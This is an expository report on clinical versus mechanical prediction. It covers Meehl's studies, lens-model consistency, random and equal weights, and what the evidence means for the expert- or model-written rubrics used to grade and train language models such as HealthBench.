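# Outcome-fitted rules and expert-written rubrics as two kinds of mechanical judgment

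## Two kinds of fixed rule: fitted to outcomes or written by experts

Mechanical judgment means combining the facts of a case by a fixed procedure, so that the same facts always give the same result, as when a lender computes a credit score. Holistic judgment, which psychologists also call clinical judgment, means that a person combines the information in their head, perhaps after discussing it with colleagues. Researchers have compared the two since the 1920s, and fixed rules have usually matched or beaten the experts.

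The fixed rules in those comparisons were made in two ways. To make an outcome-fitted rule, someone collected past cases, recorded what happened in each, and chose the weights that would have predicted those results best. An expert-written rubric is a list of things to look for, usually with points attached, that experts wrote without such a record. The difference matters more now that developers of language models (AI programs that write text in reply to a prompt) grade and train them with rubrics, most of which are not based on recorded results.

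Psychologists use "criterion" for the result that a rule should predict, such as survival, reoffending or college grades, while AI papers use it for a single line of a rubric. To avoid confusion, this report calls the result the "outcome" and the line an "item."

### Meehl's question

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the comparison between human judgment and formulas its lasting form in his 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He asked whether a human or a formula should combine the interview ratings, test scores and life-history facts already collected about a person to predict how that person will do. A later review of his work, *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), credits him with moving this question to the centre of applied psychology. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*,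 Grove and Meehl (1996) argue that a scientist looking for ideas can use both methods, but that one or the other has to produce the prediction when a decision about one patient or applicant is due.

Whether a judgment is mechanical depends only on how its inputs are combined, so people can supply all of the inputs. In one study that Meehl reviewed, skilled readers of case files rated a set of fairly complex factors, and a crude formula that combined their ratings correlated 0.52 with the outcome in a new sample of 47 cases. When the same readers made overall predictions from the same interviews, they did no better than chance.

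Grove and Meehl call a method mechanical if someone else could reproduce its output exactly. This includes regression equations with optimised weights, unweighted sums, lookup tables and computer programs. Three early rules show how much such methods can vary. Sarbin forecast the grades of Minnesota freshmen by having a clerk put their high-school rank and an aptitude score into an equation derived from an earlier group of students. In 1928, Burgess took 21 facts about each of 3,000 Illinois parolees and counted how many were favourable to success, using expert opinion to classify each fact. Wittman rated schizophrenic patients before electroshock therapy on 30 items, some factual, such as the duration of the illness, and some interpretive, such as "anal-erotic" character. Wittman set the weights by judgment, based on each item's importance in previous studies.

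Sarbin's rule is fully outcome-fitted, while those of Burgess and Wittman look much more like expert-written rubrics. But Burgess knew who had succeeded on parole, and Wittman had a staff assessment of each patient after treatment, so both could check whether their rules worked. Outcome data can be used to set a rule's weights or to check the finished rule, and a rule can be checked against outcomes without being fitted to them.

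### The parts of a rule

Any rule of this type has a list of items, a way of scoring each one, a weight for each item (even if every weight is 1), and a procedure that turns the weighted scores into a total. If the rule has to produce a decision, it also needs a cut-off, such as a minimum score for parole. The last part is a check against results, which is easy to overlook because it happens outside the rule.

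| Part | Outcome-fitted rule | Expert-written rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Experts propose candidates; the data often decide which ones stay | Experts or a language model write them |
| Item scoring | Records, tests or trained raters | A person or a language model answers yes or no |
| Weights | A statistical procedure estimates them from past cases | The writers assign points by how important each item seems to them |
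| Total | Weighted sum, often converted to a probability | Weighted sum, usually divided by the points available |
| Cut-off | Analysts can set it from observed frequencies and the cost of each kind of error | Often none; otherwise a panel of experts sets it |
| Check | Predictions for new cases against what happened | Agreement between graders, or between a grader and experts |

Real rules often mix the two kinds. Experts may choose the items and leave the weights to a regression. *Man vs Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) starts from the point that wherever outcomes are on record, a decision maker can replace their own judgment with the best-fitting formula. Where no outcomes are on record, a decision maker can use a model of the judge. This is a formula fitted to an expert's own past judgments and then used in the expert's place, so its weights are fitted without any outcome data. AI developers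 do something similar when they fit the weights of a rubric to preference labels, which are records that a person or a model preferred one of two answers. The statistics look the same as for outcome-fitted rules, but the formula predicts an opinion.

### Correlation and AUC

Psychologists call how well a rule's scores track an outcome its validity, and studies often report it as a correlation. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means that the scores have no straight-line relation to the outcome. For example, five students might have rule scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and later earn grades of 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5 on a five-point scale. Both sets average 3. Multiplying each student's distance from the average score by their distance from the average grade and adding up the products gives 2 + 2 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 8. The largest total possible with these two sets of numbers is 10, so the correlation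 is 0.8. Few rules about people reach a correlation that high. Grove and Meehl treat an increase in correlation from 0.50 to 0.57 as equivalent to an increase from 50 per cent correct predictions to 60 per cent.

The AUC suits outcomes that either happen or do not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it, and guessing gives 0.5. Suppose two people who reoffended scored 7 and 4, and three who did not scored 5, 3 and 2. The reoffender has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, all except 4 against 5, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A tied pair would count as half.

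The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A rule that gave every future reoffender a 20 per cent risk and everybody else 10 per cent would have a perfect AUC of 1, even though its probabilities would be badly wrong. Such a rule would be poorly calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities would not match the observed frequencies. All of these measures require recorded outcomes as well as scores.

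### How a rubric becomes a score or a reward

Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the AI rubric to educational testing and define it as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's output. In their survey, experts write some rubrics, language models write others, and people revise some of the models' drafts. Scoring varies less, and according to *ExecRubrics* (2026), most current systems still use a weighted sum of checklist items, with a person or a language model judging whether the answer satisfies each one.

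Each prompt, such as a patient's question, comes with a list of weighted items, often written for that prompt alone. The model under test writes an answer, and a second language model, the judge model, marks each item yes or no. A formula combines the marks into one score. The average score over many prompts serves as the model's grade. Individual scores can also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, a training method in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and is then adjusted to make the higher-scoring ones more likely.

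Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula in a form that also handles faults, which carry negative weights. Write w for an item's weight, and let g be 1 if the judge model finds that the item holds for the answer and 0 if not. Then

reward = [ sum of w × g over the positive items + sum of |w| × (1 − g) over the negative items ] ÷ sum of |w| over all items

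An answer earns points for each good thing it does and each fault it avoids, and its reward is the points earned divided by the total available. For example, if four items have weights 5, 3, 2 and −4, an answer that meets the first and third and avoids the fault earns 5 + 2 + 4 = 11 of 14 points, a reward of 0.79. If it had committed the fault, it would have earned 7 points, a reward of 0.5.

An empty answer also commits no faults, so it scores 4/14, or 0.29, under this formula. A common alternative subtracts the points for faults and divides by the positive points only, which gives the three answers 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The two formulas always rank answers to a single prompt in the same order, because one is a shifted and rescaled version of the other. They can disagree across prompts because the shift depends on how many negative points each rubric contains. So even computing the total, the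 most mechanical part of the rule, requires someone to choose a formula.

### Who wrote the items and the weights

HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, tests how well language models handle conversations about health. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 rubric items for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 items per conversation. Most items apply to only one conversation. The physicians also set the weights, from −10 to +10 points, and the judge model is OpenAI's GPT-4.1. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reused part of the rubric to grade Google's AI-written search summaries. Of the 41,180 items, 12,218 described content to avoid, and GPT-4.1 graded each item in a separate request.

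*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) includes a worked case about a haemophilia patient whose joint bleed will not stop and whose blood pressure is falling. The rubric awards 10 points for telling the user, within the first two sentences, to call for help, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for a specific dose of clotting factor. It deducts 10 for failing to direct the user to emergency help. The graded answer mentioned fluids and did none of the rest, so it scored 7 − 10 = −3 out of a possible 25. Because two criteria cover the emergency instruction, an answer that gives it in the third sentence loses 10 points against the ideal, and one that never gives it loses 20. Ravichandran and colleagues set negative scores to zero. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), which follows the official HealthBench protocol, lets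 conversation scores fall below zero and averages them with equal weight.

The instructions printed in *PanCanBench* (2026), a sister benchmark on pancreatic cancer, told rubric writers to give each item up to 10 points according to its clinical and informational importance, with little other guidance on weights. *GAPS* (2025) similarly criticizes HealthBench because people wrote and weighted its items without a transparent reason for ranking one above another or a formal link to the hierarchy of medical evidence. *GAPS* is a rival benchmark with a rubric derived from clinical guidelines, so its criticism is not disinterested, but it looks fair. A guideline would at least supply a reason for each weight, though it would not record what happened to patients who got one answer rather than another.

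HealthBench has no cut-off, but ClinConsensus gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10 of its 30 items, a threshold that physicians' ratings helped to set. On ClinConsensus, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scores 52.1 per cent with simple partial credit and 32.9 per cent with the cut-off. HealthBench is checked by measuring agreement with doctors. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) report in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* that GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians on whether an answer meets an item about as often as physicians agree with each other, between 55 and 75 per cent of the time.

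Experts were less directly involved in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the data company Scale AI. The researchers wanted to train a small model on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, far too many for physicians to write rubrics for. Language models wrote the items instead, GPT-4o for medicine and o3-mini for science, using a reference answer to each question. The writing model also labelled every item Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall, and the researchers set the weights for these labels at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, respectively. They phrased the pitfalls positively ("the response avoids misinformation"), so a satisfied pitfall item adds to the score, which is equivalent to the formula above. GPT-4o-mini acted as judge.

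The model that wrote the rubrics also proposed its own weights, which did not match those in the researchers' table. In a printed rubric on how much bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis, it gave each Essential item a weight of 5 and the Pitfall a weight of −1, so the Pitfall counted a fifth as much as an Essential item. In the researchers' table, it counts nine-tenths as much. Nothing in the set-up could show which weighting was closer to right.

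Gunjal and colleagues also tried a version in which the judge model sees all the rubric items and their labels, then gives the answer a single mark from 1 to 10. That version did best overall. It uses a rubric, but in Meehl's terms it is holistic judgment, with a language model in place of the clinician. It improved on a baseline whose judge had no rubric by up to 31 per cent on HealthBench and 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with known right answers. The gap between these gains proves little because the tests cover different subjects, but only GPQA-Diamond measures the model against something other than another rubric.

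### What the outcomes were doing

The comparative studies that established the reputation of fixed rules included many rules whose weights were not fitted to outcomes. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, reproduces Meehl's count of the studies whose rules used several variables: seven used weights from efficient statistical fitting, and eight used weights set by judgment or another rough method. Grove and Meehl's later collection of 136 studies, in which clinicians came out ahead in only 8, also includes both kinds of rule, though the best results there came from weighted linear formulas such as regression. On this evidence, a rule can do well without fitted weights, which is encouraging for rubrics.

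But every one of those studies had recorded outcomes, without which nobody could have said which method did better. Grove and Meehl remark that the weights Wittman chose by judgment were probably not the best ones, and that with 30 items this hardly matters unless some of the items should not have been there at all. Making sure that every item belongs is the difficult part. Wittman's treatment results could in principle expose an item that did not belong, but someone writing a rubric for chatbot answers has no such results.

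Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, make this point about medicine as a whole. They find that, among recent general-purpose medical models, only those built from electronic health records learned from what happened to treated patients. The others learned about treatment from publications, guidelines and other people's opinions. Kaul and Khurshid argue that treating opinion as the truth makes it hard to recognise a system that does better than the experts. Their position paper does not settle how much worse rubrics perform in practice because they are not fitted to outcomes. That depends on which parts of the evidence for fixed rules rely on outcome data.

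## Which rules beat expert judgment in the comparative studies

If regression equations won most of the comparisons between fixed rules and experts, those wins would be weak evidence about rules that experts write themselves. Three large reviews pool the comparisons, and one lists the type of rule for every sample, which allows a direct count.

### The tally of 136 studies

Grove and Meehl summarised Grove's review in 1996, and he published it in full with four colleagues in 2000. It covered 136 studies in English since the 1920s that predicted human behaviour or a matter of health, such as a diagnosis, and reported the accuracy of at least one human judgment and one mechanical prediction. The studies contained 617 separate comparisons. For each study, Grove took the median difference in accuracy between the two methods, and he counted a win only if it was at least as large as the difference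 between 50 and 60 per cent correct. By that standard, the fixed rules won in 64 studies, the clinicians won in 8, and the two were roughly level in the other 64. Grove and Meehl found nothing that the eight had in common, and attributed them to chance and to the extra information that clinicians often had.

They would also give near-ties to the formula, because it costs less. Meehl estimated that a case conference costs at least twelve times as much as a clerk with an equation. This argument applies only partly to rubrics. Physicians wrote most HealthBench items for a single conversation, so the cost per answer is low only when a developer scores a great many answers to the same prompt.

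The tally combines all kinds of rule. If a study tried both a regression and a simple count of favourable facts, the results for both went into one median, and the 1996 article does not report how many of the 136 studies used each kind. It ranks the kinds without giving figures, placing "unweighted sums of raw scores" below the weighted linear formulas.

The remark is about raw scores, and adding an 800-point test score to a four-point grade average leaves the grades with almost no influence on the total. Equal weighting usually means putting the items on a common scale first, so the remark is weak evidence against it. In the same article, Grove and Meehl cite work, including Dawes's, in which equal weights or even randomly scrambled ones did remarkably well.

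In another breakdown, formulas in which one item changes the effect of another did better on average than plain sums, but the difference falls to about two percentage points in the hit rate without a 1965 study by Goldberg. In that study, judges made diagnoses from a personality questionnaire. They learned at once whether each answer was right, over 861 trials, and still did much worse than an equation that gave four variables equal weight. The equal weights make the equation resemble a rubric, but Goldberg had compared a very large number of formulas, so the outcomes may have determined which equation stood out even if nobody used them to fit its weights.

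### Two rules with hand-set weights

Burgess's parole tally and Wittman's scale for electroshock patients are the clearest early cases of a rule without fitted weights, and both did well. Three prison psychiatrists judged Burgess's parolees too. They were slightly better than the tally at predicting success on parole and much worse at predicting failure, and they left a sizeable share of the cases undecided, while the tally made a prediction for every parolee. Experts who are allowed to skip hard cases have an advantage, so Grove left some comparisons out of his review.

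Wittman's result was more lopsided. Among patients who went into remission, the scale was right for 90 per cent and the psychiatrists for 52 per cent. Among those who did not improve, the scale was right for 85 per cent and the psychiatrists for 49 per cent. Over all 343 patients, the scale was right for about 81 per cent and the psychiatrists for about 45 per cent, but these figures are approximate because they come from a graph. The staff who judged the results of treatment had probably heard the earlier forecasts, which would have made the psychiatrists look more accurate, so the true gap may have been wider.

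However, Wittman's weights drew partly on previous studies of patients with known results. The scale therefore resembles a rubric derived from clinical guidelines, like the one in GAPS, more than one whose writers assign points by their own sense of what matters.

### A count by type of rule

*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) covered 56 years of research on predictions by mental health practitioners. Across 92 effect sizes from 67 studies, statistical methods were somewhat more accurate overall, with a 13 per cent increase in accuracy in the 48 effect sizes from the most stringent studies. The size of the advantage varied with the type of formula, the kind of prediction, the setting and the amount of information available, so the average across all formulas may not hold for a particular type.

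Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, gathered 25 samples from 17 studies of hiring and university admissions. In each, a rule and a human judge predicted the same outcome, such as grades, supervisors' ratings or promotion. They counted regression, equal weighting and more complex formulas as mechanical. They left out results where researchers had chosen the rule's items by checking which ones predicted the outcome, since this would have given the rule an unfair advantage. The breakdown below sorts the 25 samples by type of rule. The lead is the rule's correlation with the outcome minus the judges' correlation, before any correction.

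| Type of rule | Samples | Rule ahead | Range of leads | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression or a similar fitted formula | 14 | 14 | 0.01 to 0.43 | 0.095 |
| Equal weights | 8 | 8 | 0.07 to 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Unequal weights, origin not given | 1 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Test composite, or a mix of methods | 2 | 2 | 0.09 and 0.19 | 0.14 |

Most of the rules are fitted, but the equal-weight rules beat the judges in all eight of their samples, by about the same margin as the fitted rules. Those eight samples are a narrow base, though. They come from only four sources, three are personal communications, and two come from Kuncel's own master's thesis. All eight concern work. Where the table lists the items, they include assessment-centre exercises, in which trained observers rate candidates on simulated work tasks, usually alongside ability tests. These are professional measurements,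 very different from a yes-or-no judgment of whether a paragraph mentions fluids.

The one rule that did worse than expert judgment may be the closest to a weighted rubric. In a 1964 study by Robertson and Hall, a sum of ability and achievement measures with unequal weights correlated 0.54 with later academic success, while faculty ratings correlated 0.74. Kuncel and colleagues treat the rule's figure as an ordinary correlation rather than a fitted one, which suggests that nobody estimated the weights from those students. With only 38 students, the study proves little.

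Models of the judge, which are formulas fitted to an expert's own past judgments, barely appear in this collection. A 1971 study by Wiggins and Kohen used them to predict graduate students' grades, but its entry gives a single correlation of 0.59 for these models and ordinary regression combined, against 0.40 for the judges. The combined figure doesn't show how much each method improved on the judges.

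### Whether the fitted rules faced new cases

A regression picks the weights that best fit its sample, including the sample's chance patterns, so its correlation in that sample overstates how well it will predict for new people. Psychologists call the drop in correlation shrinkage. Sarbin avoided the problem by testing his equation on a later class of students. It beat the counsellors for men, with a correlation of 0.45 against 0.35, and roughly matched them for women, at 0.70 against 0.69.

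Where the samples had supplied both the weights and the test, Kuncel and colleagues estimated the loss with a formula that Browne published in 1975. Write R for the correlation that the best possible weights would reach in the whole population, N for the number of people behind the estimated weights, and p for the number of predictors. Then

squared correlation on new cases = [ (N − p − 3) × R⁴ + R² ] ÷ [ (N − 2p − 2) × R² + p ]

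If R is 0.70, six weights estimated from 200 people should reach 0.69 on new cases. Six weights estimated from 35 people should reach 0.64, and twelve weights from the same 35 people only 0.57. Equal weights avoid this loss because they aren't estimated from the sample. One of the fitted samples in the collection had 35 people, and it has the largest lead in the table, 0.78 against 0.35.

The correction changes the result most for promotion and advancement at work. It lowers the rules' average from 0.50 to 0.36, the same as the assessors' average, and Kuncel and colleagues describe the rules' advantage as eliminated but not reversed. But the tie depends on one sample of 270 people, in which an equal-weight rule beat the assessors by 0.37 to 0.23 and needed no correction. Without that sample, the four fitted regressions average about 0.35 on new cases, below the 0.44 average of the assessors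 they were compared with. The corrected estimate is severe because an organisation can refit its weights as records accumulate, and Kuncel and colleagues treat it as a lower bound.

For job performance, their headline result is 0.44 for rules, after a milder correction, against 0.28 for judges, an improvement of more than 50 per cent. The 0.44 is probably too high. The summary table gives the rules an uncorrected average of 0.47, but the nine samples listed in the same article average 0.38 when weighted by size. The same calculation reproduces every other uncorrected average in the summary table, so one of the two tables probably contains an error. At 0.38, the rules would still clearly beat the judges, by about a third.

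### What the experts knew

Grove left out any study in which the formula had data that the clinician lacked, to address critics' objection that experts did worse because the researchers withheld information they normally use. In most of the studies he kept, the clinician had all the formula's data and more. Extra information can be of little help, as in a 1947 study of 3,246 people for the US Navy, which is in the hiring and admissions collection. Interviewers who had the ability-test scores made predictions that correlated 0.41 with later grades, while a composite of the test scores alone correlated 0.50.

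That reply is weaker for facts so rare that nobody building a formula would include them. Meehl's example is a professor who has just broken a leg and who, according to an equation, has an 84 per cent chance of going to the cinema on Friday. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the equation. Grove and Meehl accept this but argue that clinicians' overrides are, on balance, mistakes. Clinician and equation are right equally often when they agree, so any difference in their overall accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree. If overrides were right more often than not, clinicians would be more accurate overall, and they are not.

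The arithmetic is sound, but it counts all disagreements between clinician and rule alike. Grove and Meehl concede that in many of them the clinician has no special fact and is only weighting the same facts badly or inconsistently. These disagreements could outnumber a smaller set of good overrides and hide them in the total. If so, telling clinicians never to override the rule would make their predictions worse. In 1996, Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement.

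Burgess applied one list to 3,000 men, so he could not include a fact that, like the broken leg, mattered in only one case. A physician who writes a rubric for a single conversation can include such a fact, for example a joint bleed in a patient whose blood pressure is falling. But a rubric written for one case can't be checked against other cases to see whether its items belong.

### Distant outcomes and missing equations

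Grove and Meehl answer seventeen objections, but they don't address the objection that the studies chose outcomes that arrive quickly, such as first-year grades, over ones that matter more and take longer. Their collection partly answers it, since the outcomes include parole violation, recovery from cancer and business failure. The hiring and admissions data leave some doubt. The rules had their largest relative lead on training performance, at 0.31 against 0.16 for expert judgment. After the severe correction, they had no lead on advancement or on a group of academic outcomes that includes finishing a degree. This is at most a hint that the rules' lead is smaller on slower outcomes, because each figure comes from only two to five samples and combines different kinds of rule.

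Practitioners also complain that nobody has an equation for their particular problem, and most people who write rubrics are in that situation. Kuncel and colleagues suggest that an organisation with too few cases for a regression can take weights from published research or have several experts set them. They add that an expert's own weights, used consistently in an equation, would still beat the expert. That may be right, but none of the 25 samples clearly tests it. The closest to a test is the rule that lost to the faculty ratings.

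### How many of the rules resemble a rubric

Eight of the fifteen rules in Meehl's 1954 count had rough or judgmental weights. In the hiring and admissions collection, eight of 25 rules had equal weights, and the rule that lost in 1964 may have had them too. So where a count is possible, between about a third and just over half of the rules had weights that were not fitted to outcomes, and in hiring and admissions all but one of those rules beat expert judgment. Fixed rules therefore do not owe their record to fitted weights.

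A rubric, however, consists of statements about a piece of writing, usually gives them different numbers of points, and grades something that already exists, whereas every rule in the hiring and admissions collection predicts how a person will do later. Only Wittman's scale used interpretive items with unequal, hand-set weights and clearly beat the experts, and that result comes from a single 1941 study.

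The nearest thing to an endorsement of rubric writing is Grove and Meehl's suggestion that clinics whose borrowed formula does not work could build a new one by the Delphi method, in which experts revise their opinions after seeing one another's until the group can pool them. Such a rule, they write, "will almost certainly do as well as they are doing and probably somewhat better." They cite no comparison to support this expectation, but they assume the clinic counts its hits and misses over a few hundred cases, so the staff would find out if the expectation was wrong.

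## Consistency, the gain that needs no outcome data

Kuncel and colleagues remark that a formula using an expert's own weights would predict better than the expert. The formula contains only what the expert put into it, but it gives the same answer to the same case every time. Goldberg points out that clinicians have off days, when boredom, fatigue, illness or distraction leads them to judge a case differently than they would have the day before. These changes have nothing to do with the patient, so in the long run they can only make predictions worse. A formula removes them without outcome data.

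To build such a copy, called a model of the judge, a researcher describes a set of cases by the same items, records an expert's judgment of each case, and runs a regression to find the weights that best predict those judgments. (This is different from the judge model that marks rubric items.) The idea goes back at least to 1923, when Henry Wallace, later US vice-president, proposed using such formulas to analyse "what is on the corn judge's mind" (Dawes, 1979, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*).

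### The lens model equation

The lens model, which comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, treats an expert's judgment and the outcome as two separate results of the same set of items. Its equation splits the expert's accuracy into parts:

accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

- Accuracy is the correlation between the expert's judgments and the outcome.
- Re is the correlation between the outcome and the weighted sum of the items that predicts it best. It measures how predictable the outcome is from these items.
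- Rs is the correlation between the expert's judgments and the weighted sum that imitates them best. It measures how consistently the expert applies a set of weights.
- G is the correlation between those two weighted sums. It is high when the expert's weights resemble the ones that fit the outcome.
- C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is positive when the expert notices something real that a weighted sum misses.

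If G is 0.9, Re is 0.6, Rs is 0.7 and C is 0, the expert's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.38. The expert's model has the same weights, so G and Re stay the same, but it is a weighted sum, so its Rs is 1. Its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54.

The model loses whatever the C term contributed, so an expert with enough extra insight will still outperform the model. In this example, C would have to be above about 0.28.

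Calling Rs "consistency" involves some interpretation. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) describe it as closely related to "occasion noise," the variation in one person's judgments of the same case at different times. But Rs would also be low for an expert who perfectly followed a complicated rule that no weighted sum could imitate. Goldberg answers that, in ten years of research on many kinds of clinical decision, simple regressions predicted a judge's responses about as well as the judge's own reliability allowed.

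### One case with real numbers

Goldberg tested the method on 29 clinical psychologists, who had judged from 11 personality-test scores whether each of 861 patients was neurotic or psychotic. The averages were 0.68 for G, 0.46 for Re, 0.77 for Rs and 0.08 for C. The first term of the equation is therefore 0.24, and the C term adds a little under 0.05, so the typical psychologist's accuracy was about 0.28. The typical model reached 0.31. Perfect consistency added 0.07, but most of that gain only made up for losing the small amount of insight that the formula could not copy.

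The gain was small, but 86 per cent of the models were more accurate than the psychologists they modelled. When Goldberg built each model from a tenth of the cases and tested it on the rest, 72 per cent of the models were still more accurate than the psychologists.

He also averaged the judgments of all 29 psychologists on each patient. This average reached 0.35, better than the typical model and slightly better than the model of the average itself, which reached 0.33. Averaging cancels out individual lapses, much as a formula does, and it raised Rs from 0.77 to 0.89 while keeping the group's extra insight. A rubric that beats one grader may therefore do no better than a panel, though this panel needed 29 experts per case.

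### Six ways to predict, in five data sets

Dawes put Goldberg's result beside four others. The figures are correlations with the outcome.

| Data set | Judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on new cases | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Grades of 90 Illinois students, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
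| The same 90 students, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings of 111 Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given | 0.97 |

The first column gives the average accuracy of the people making the predictions. The 0.19 for faculty ratings is the least reliable figure in the table, because it compares the admissions committee's predictions with the faculty's ratings for only 23 of the 111 students.

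In the second column, the models of the judges do better than the judges in all five data sets, by 0.03 to 0.17. The gain is largest in the Illinois student data, where each of the 80 judges did worse than their own model.

The third column tests whether the models worked because they preserved the judges' expertise. Dawes and his colleague Corrigan chose 10,000 sets of random weights for each data set, fixing only the direction in which each item should count. On average, these random formulas did about as well as the models of the judges. The judges seem to have contributed mostly their knowledge of which way each item pointed, and their opinions about how much each one mattered added little.

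Equal weights, in the fourth column, beat the models of the judges in all five data sets. In three of them, switching from the judge's weights to equal weights gained more than making the judge consistent did. This counts against assigning points by feel, although the weights a regression infers from an expert's judgments may differ from those the expert would write down.

The fifth column shows how regression performed on cases that were not used to fit its weights. Equal weights did better than regression in the student samples, by 0.60 to 0.57 and by 0.48 to 0.38. The two rows of grades cover the same 90 people, so this result comes from two samples rather than three. In the largest sample, regression did better, by 0.46 to 0.34. That sample had 861 patients and 11 scores, which was enough data to estimate the weights well.

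The last column gives the weights that fit the whole sample best. It is a ceiling, and a flattering one in small samples.

Goldberg's article suggests that exact weights contributed only a little to regression's lead among the 861 patients. An unweighted formula from his 1965 search, which added some of the test scores and subtracted others, reached 0.44, almost as high as the regression. The outcomes may therefore have been useful mainly for choosing the scores and their signs.

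### The loan officers

Most of the judges in that table were students or volunteers in experiments. The one published exception that Dawes knew of involved people who did the task for a living. In 1976, Libby gave 43 bank loan officers five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and asked them which 30 would go bankrupt within three years. On average, the officers classified 44.4 firms correctly and their models 43.3. Libby found that 77 per cent of the officers did better than their models, and suggested that skilled experts predicting a clear-cut event might not benefit from the method.

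Goldberg reanalysed the data the same year. Many of the ratios were highly skewed, with a few firms' values far from all the others, which can distort a weighted sum. He rescaled the ratios and rebuilt the models, and this time 72 per cent of the models beat their officers, whose judgments had not changed.

The original difference was about one firm in 60, so neither analysis is strong evidence about loan officers. But the reversal shows that a formula's success can depend on how someone scales the items before adding them. A rubric with yes-or-no items avoids this problem. Dawes adds that the ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 48 of the 60 firms correctly, a better result than 31 of the 43 officers achieved. A loan officer would have done well using only that ratio, but would first have had to know which ratio to choose.

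### Smaller gains for experts

The much larger collection in *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) covers lens model results for 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers. The average judge had an accuracy of 0.55, and the average model of a judge 0.64. The journal version (2008) covers 249 tasks, so its averages may differ a little.

The gain was 0.11 for novices but only 0.01 for experts, who appear in 27 of the tasks. Experts had a C of 0.17, compared with 0.03 for novices, so they were using valid information that a weighted sum of the listed items missed. The gain was also smaller when judges had to find or assess the items themselves (0.05) than when a researcher gave them the values (0.10). Both results suggest that writing down a physician's own weights may improve little on the physician's judgment, since physicians are experts and usually have to find the relevant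 facts in what they read.

Even 0.01 may be too high. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the models' accuracy by multiplying G by Re. They did not test the models on new cases, which they acknowledge is the only way to establish accuracy. Most of their tasks were laboratory exercises, often with only two or three items. A later review of 31 lens model studies, *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, argues that earlier reviews did not properly correct for measurement error and other flaws in study design, which may have biased their estimates.

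### Random weights against professional assessors

A model of the judge holds one person's weights constant, but in many organisations dozens of people share the cases. Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, studied 847 candidates for management jobs in three samples from two companies. Psychologists with doctorates rated each candidate on seven dimensions, such as leadership and communication, and then gave an overall rating by judgment. The outcome was a supervisor's later rating of the candidate's work.

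Yu and Kuncel compared the overall ratings with two kinds of random formula. The consistent kind applied the same seven random positive weights to every candidate in the sample, and the inconsistent kind used a new set for each candidate. They repeated each simulation 10,000 times.

| Method | Company A (231 candidates) | Company B, first sample (195) | Company B, second sample (421) |
|---|---|---|---|
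| Expert judgment | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Random weights, new for each candidate | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Random weights, the same for everyone | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Simple sum | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Best possible weights | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Changing the weights from one candidate to the next cut the accuracy of random formulas by about half. Consistent random weights beat the experts in 77 per cent of the simulations at Company A and in all of them at Company B. The experts at Company B did little better than formulas whose weights kept changing. (The published figures for the first sample there do not quite fit together. The two methods have the same average, yet the inconsistent weights beat the experts in only 8 per cent of simulations.)

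Yu and Kuncel conclude that inconsistency badly damages experts' accuracy. The simulation makes this plausible but doesn't measure it, because a psychologist who consistently gave weight to the wrong things would also score poorly. The samples pool judgments from 23 to 30 assessors, who each saw about 8 to 14 candidates on average. Some of the inconsistency must therefore be disagreement between assessors, which a shared formula removes even if every assessor is perfectly consistent.

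### Consistency in a rubric without outcomes

Dawes recommends simple formulas when nobody can measure the outcome. In his example, from 1974, the Denver police wanted a new handgun bullet, and civil liberties groups objected that it was needlessly destructive. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers what they cared about, which came down to stopping an attacker, limiting serious injury and protecting bystanders. Ballistics experts rated the available bullets on each point. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the three equally. The winning bullet was rated better than the standard one for both stopping power and injury, and the city council adopted it.

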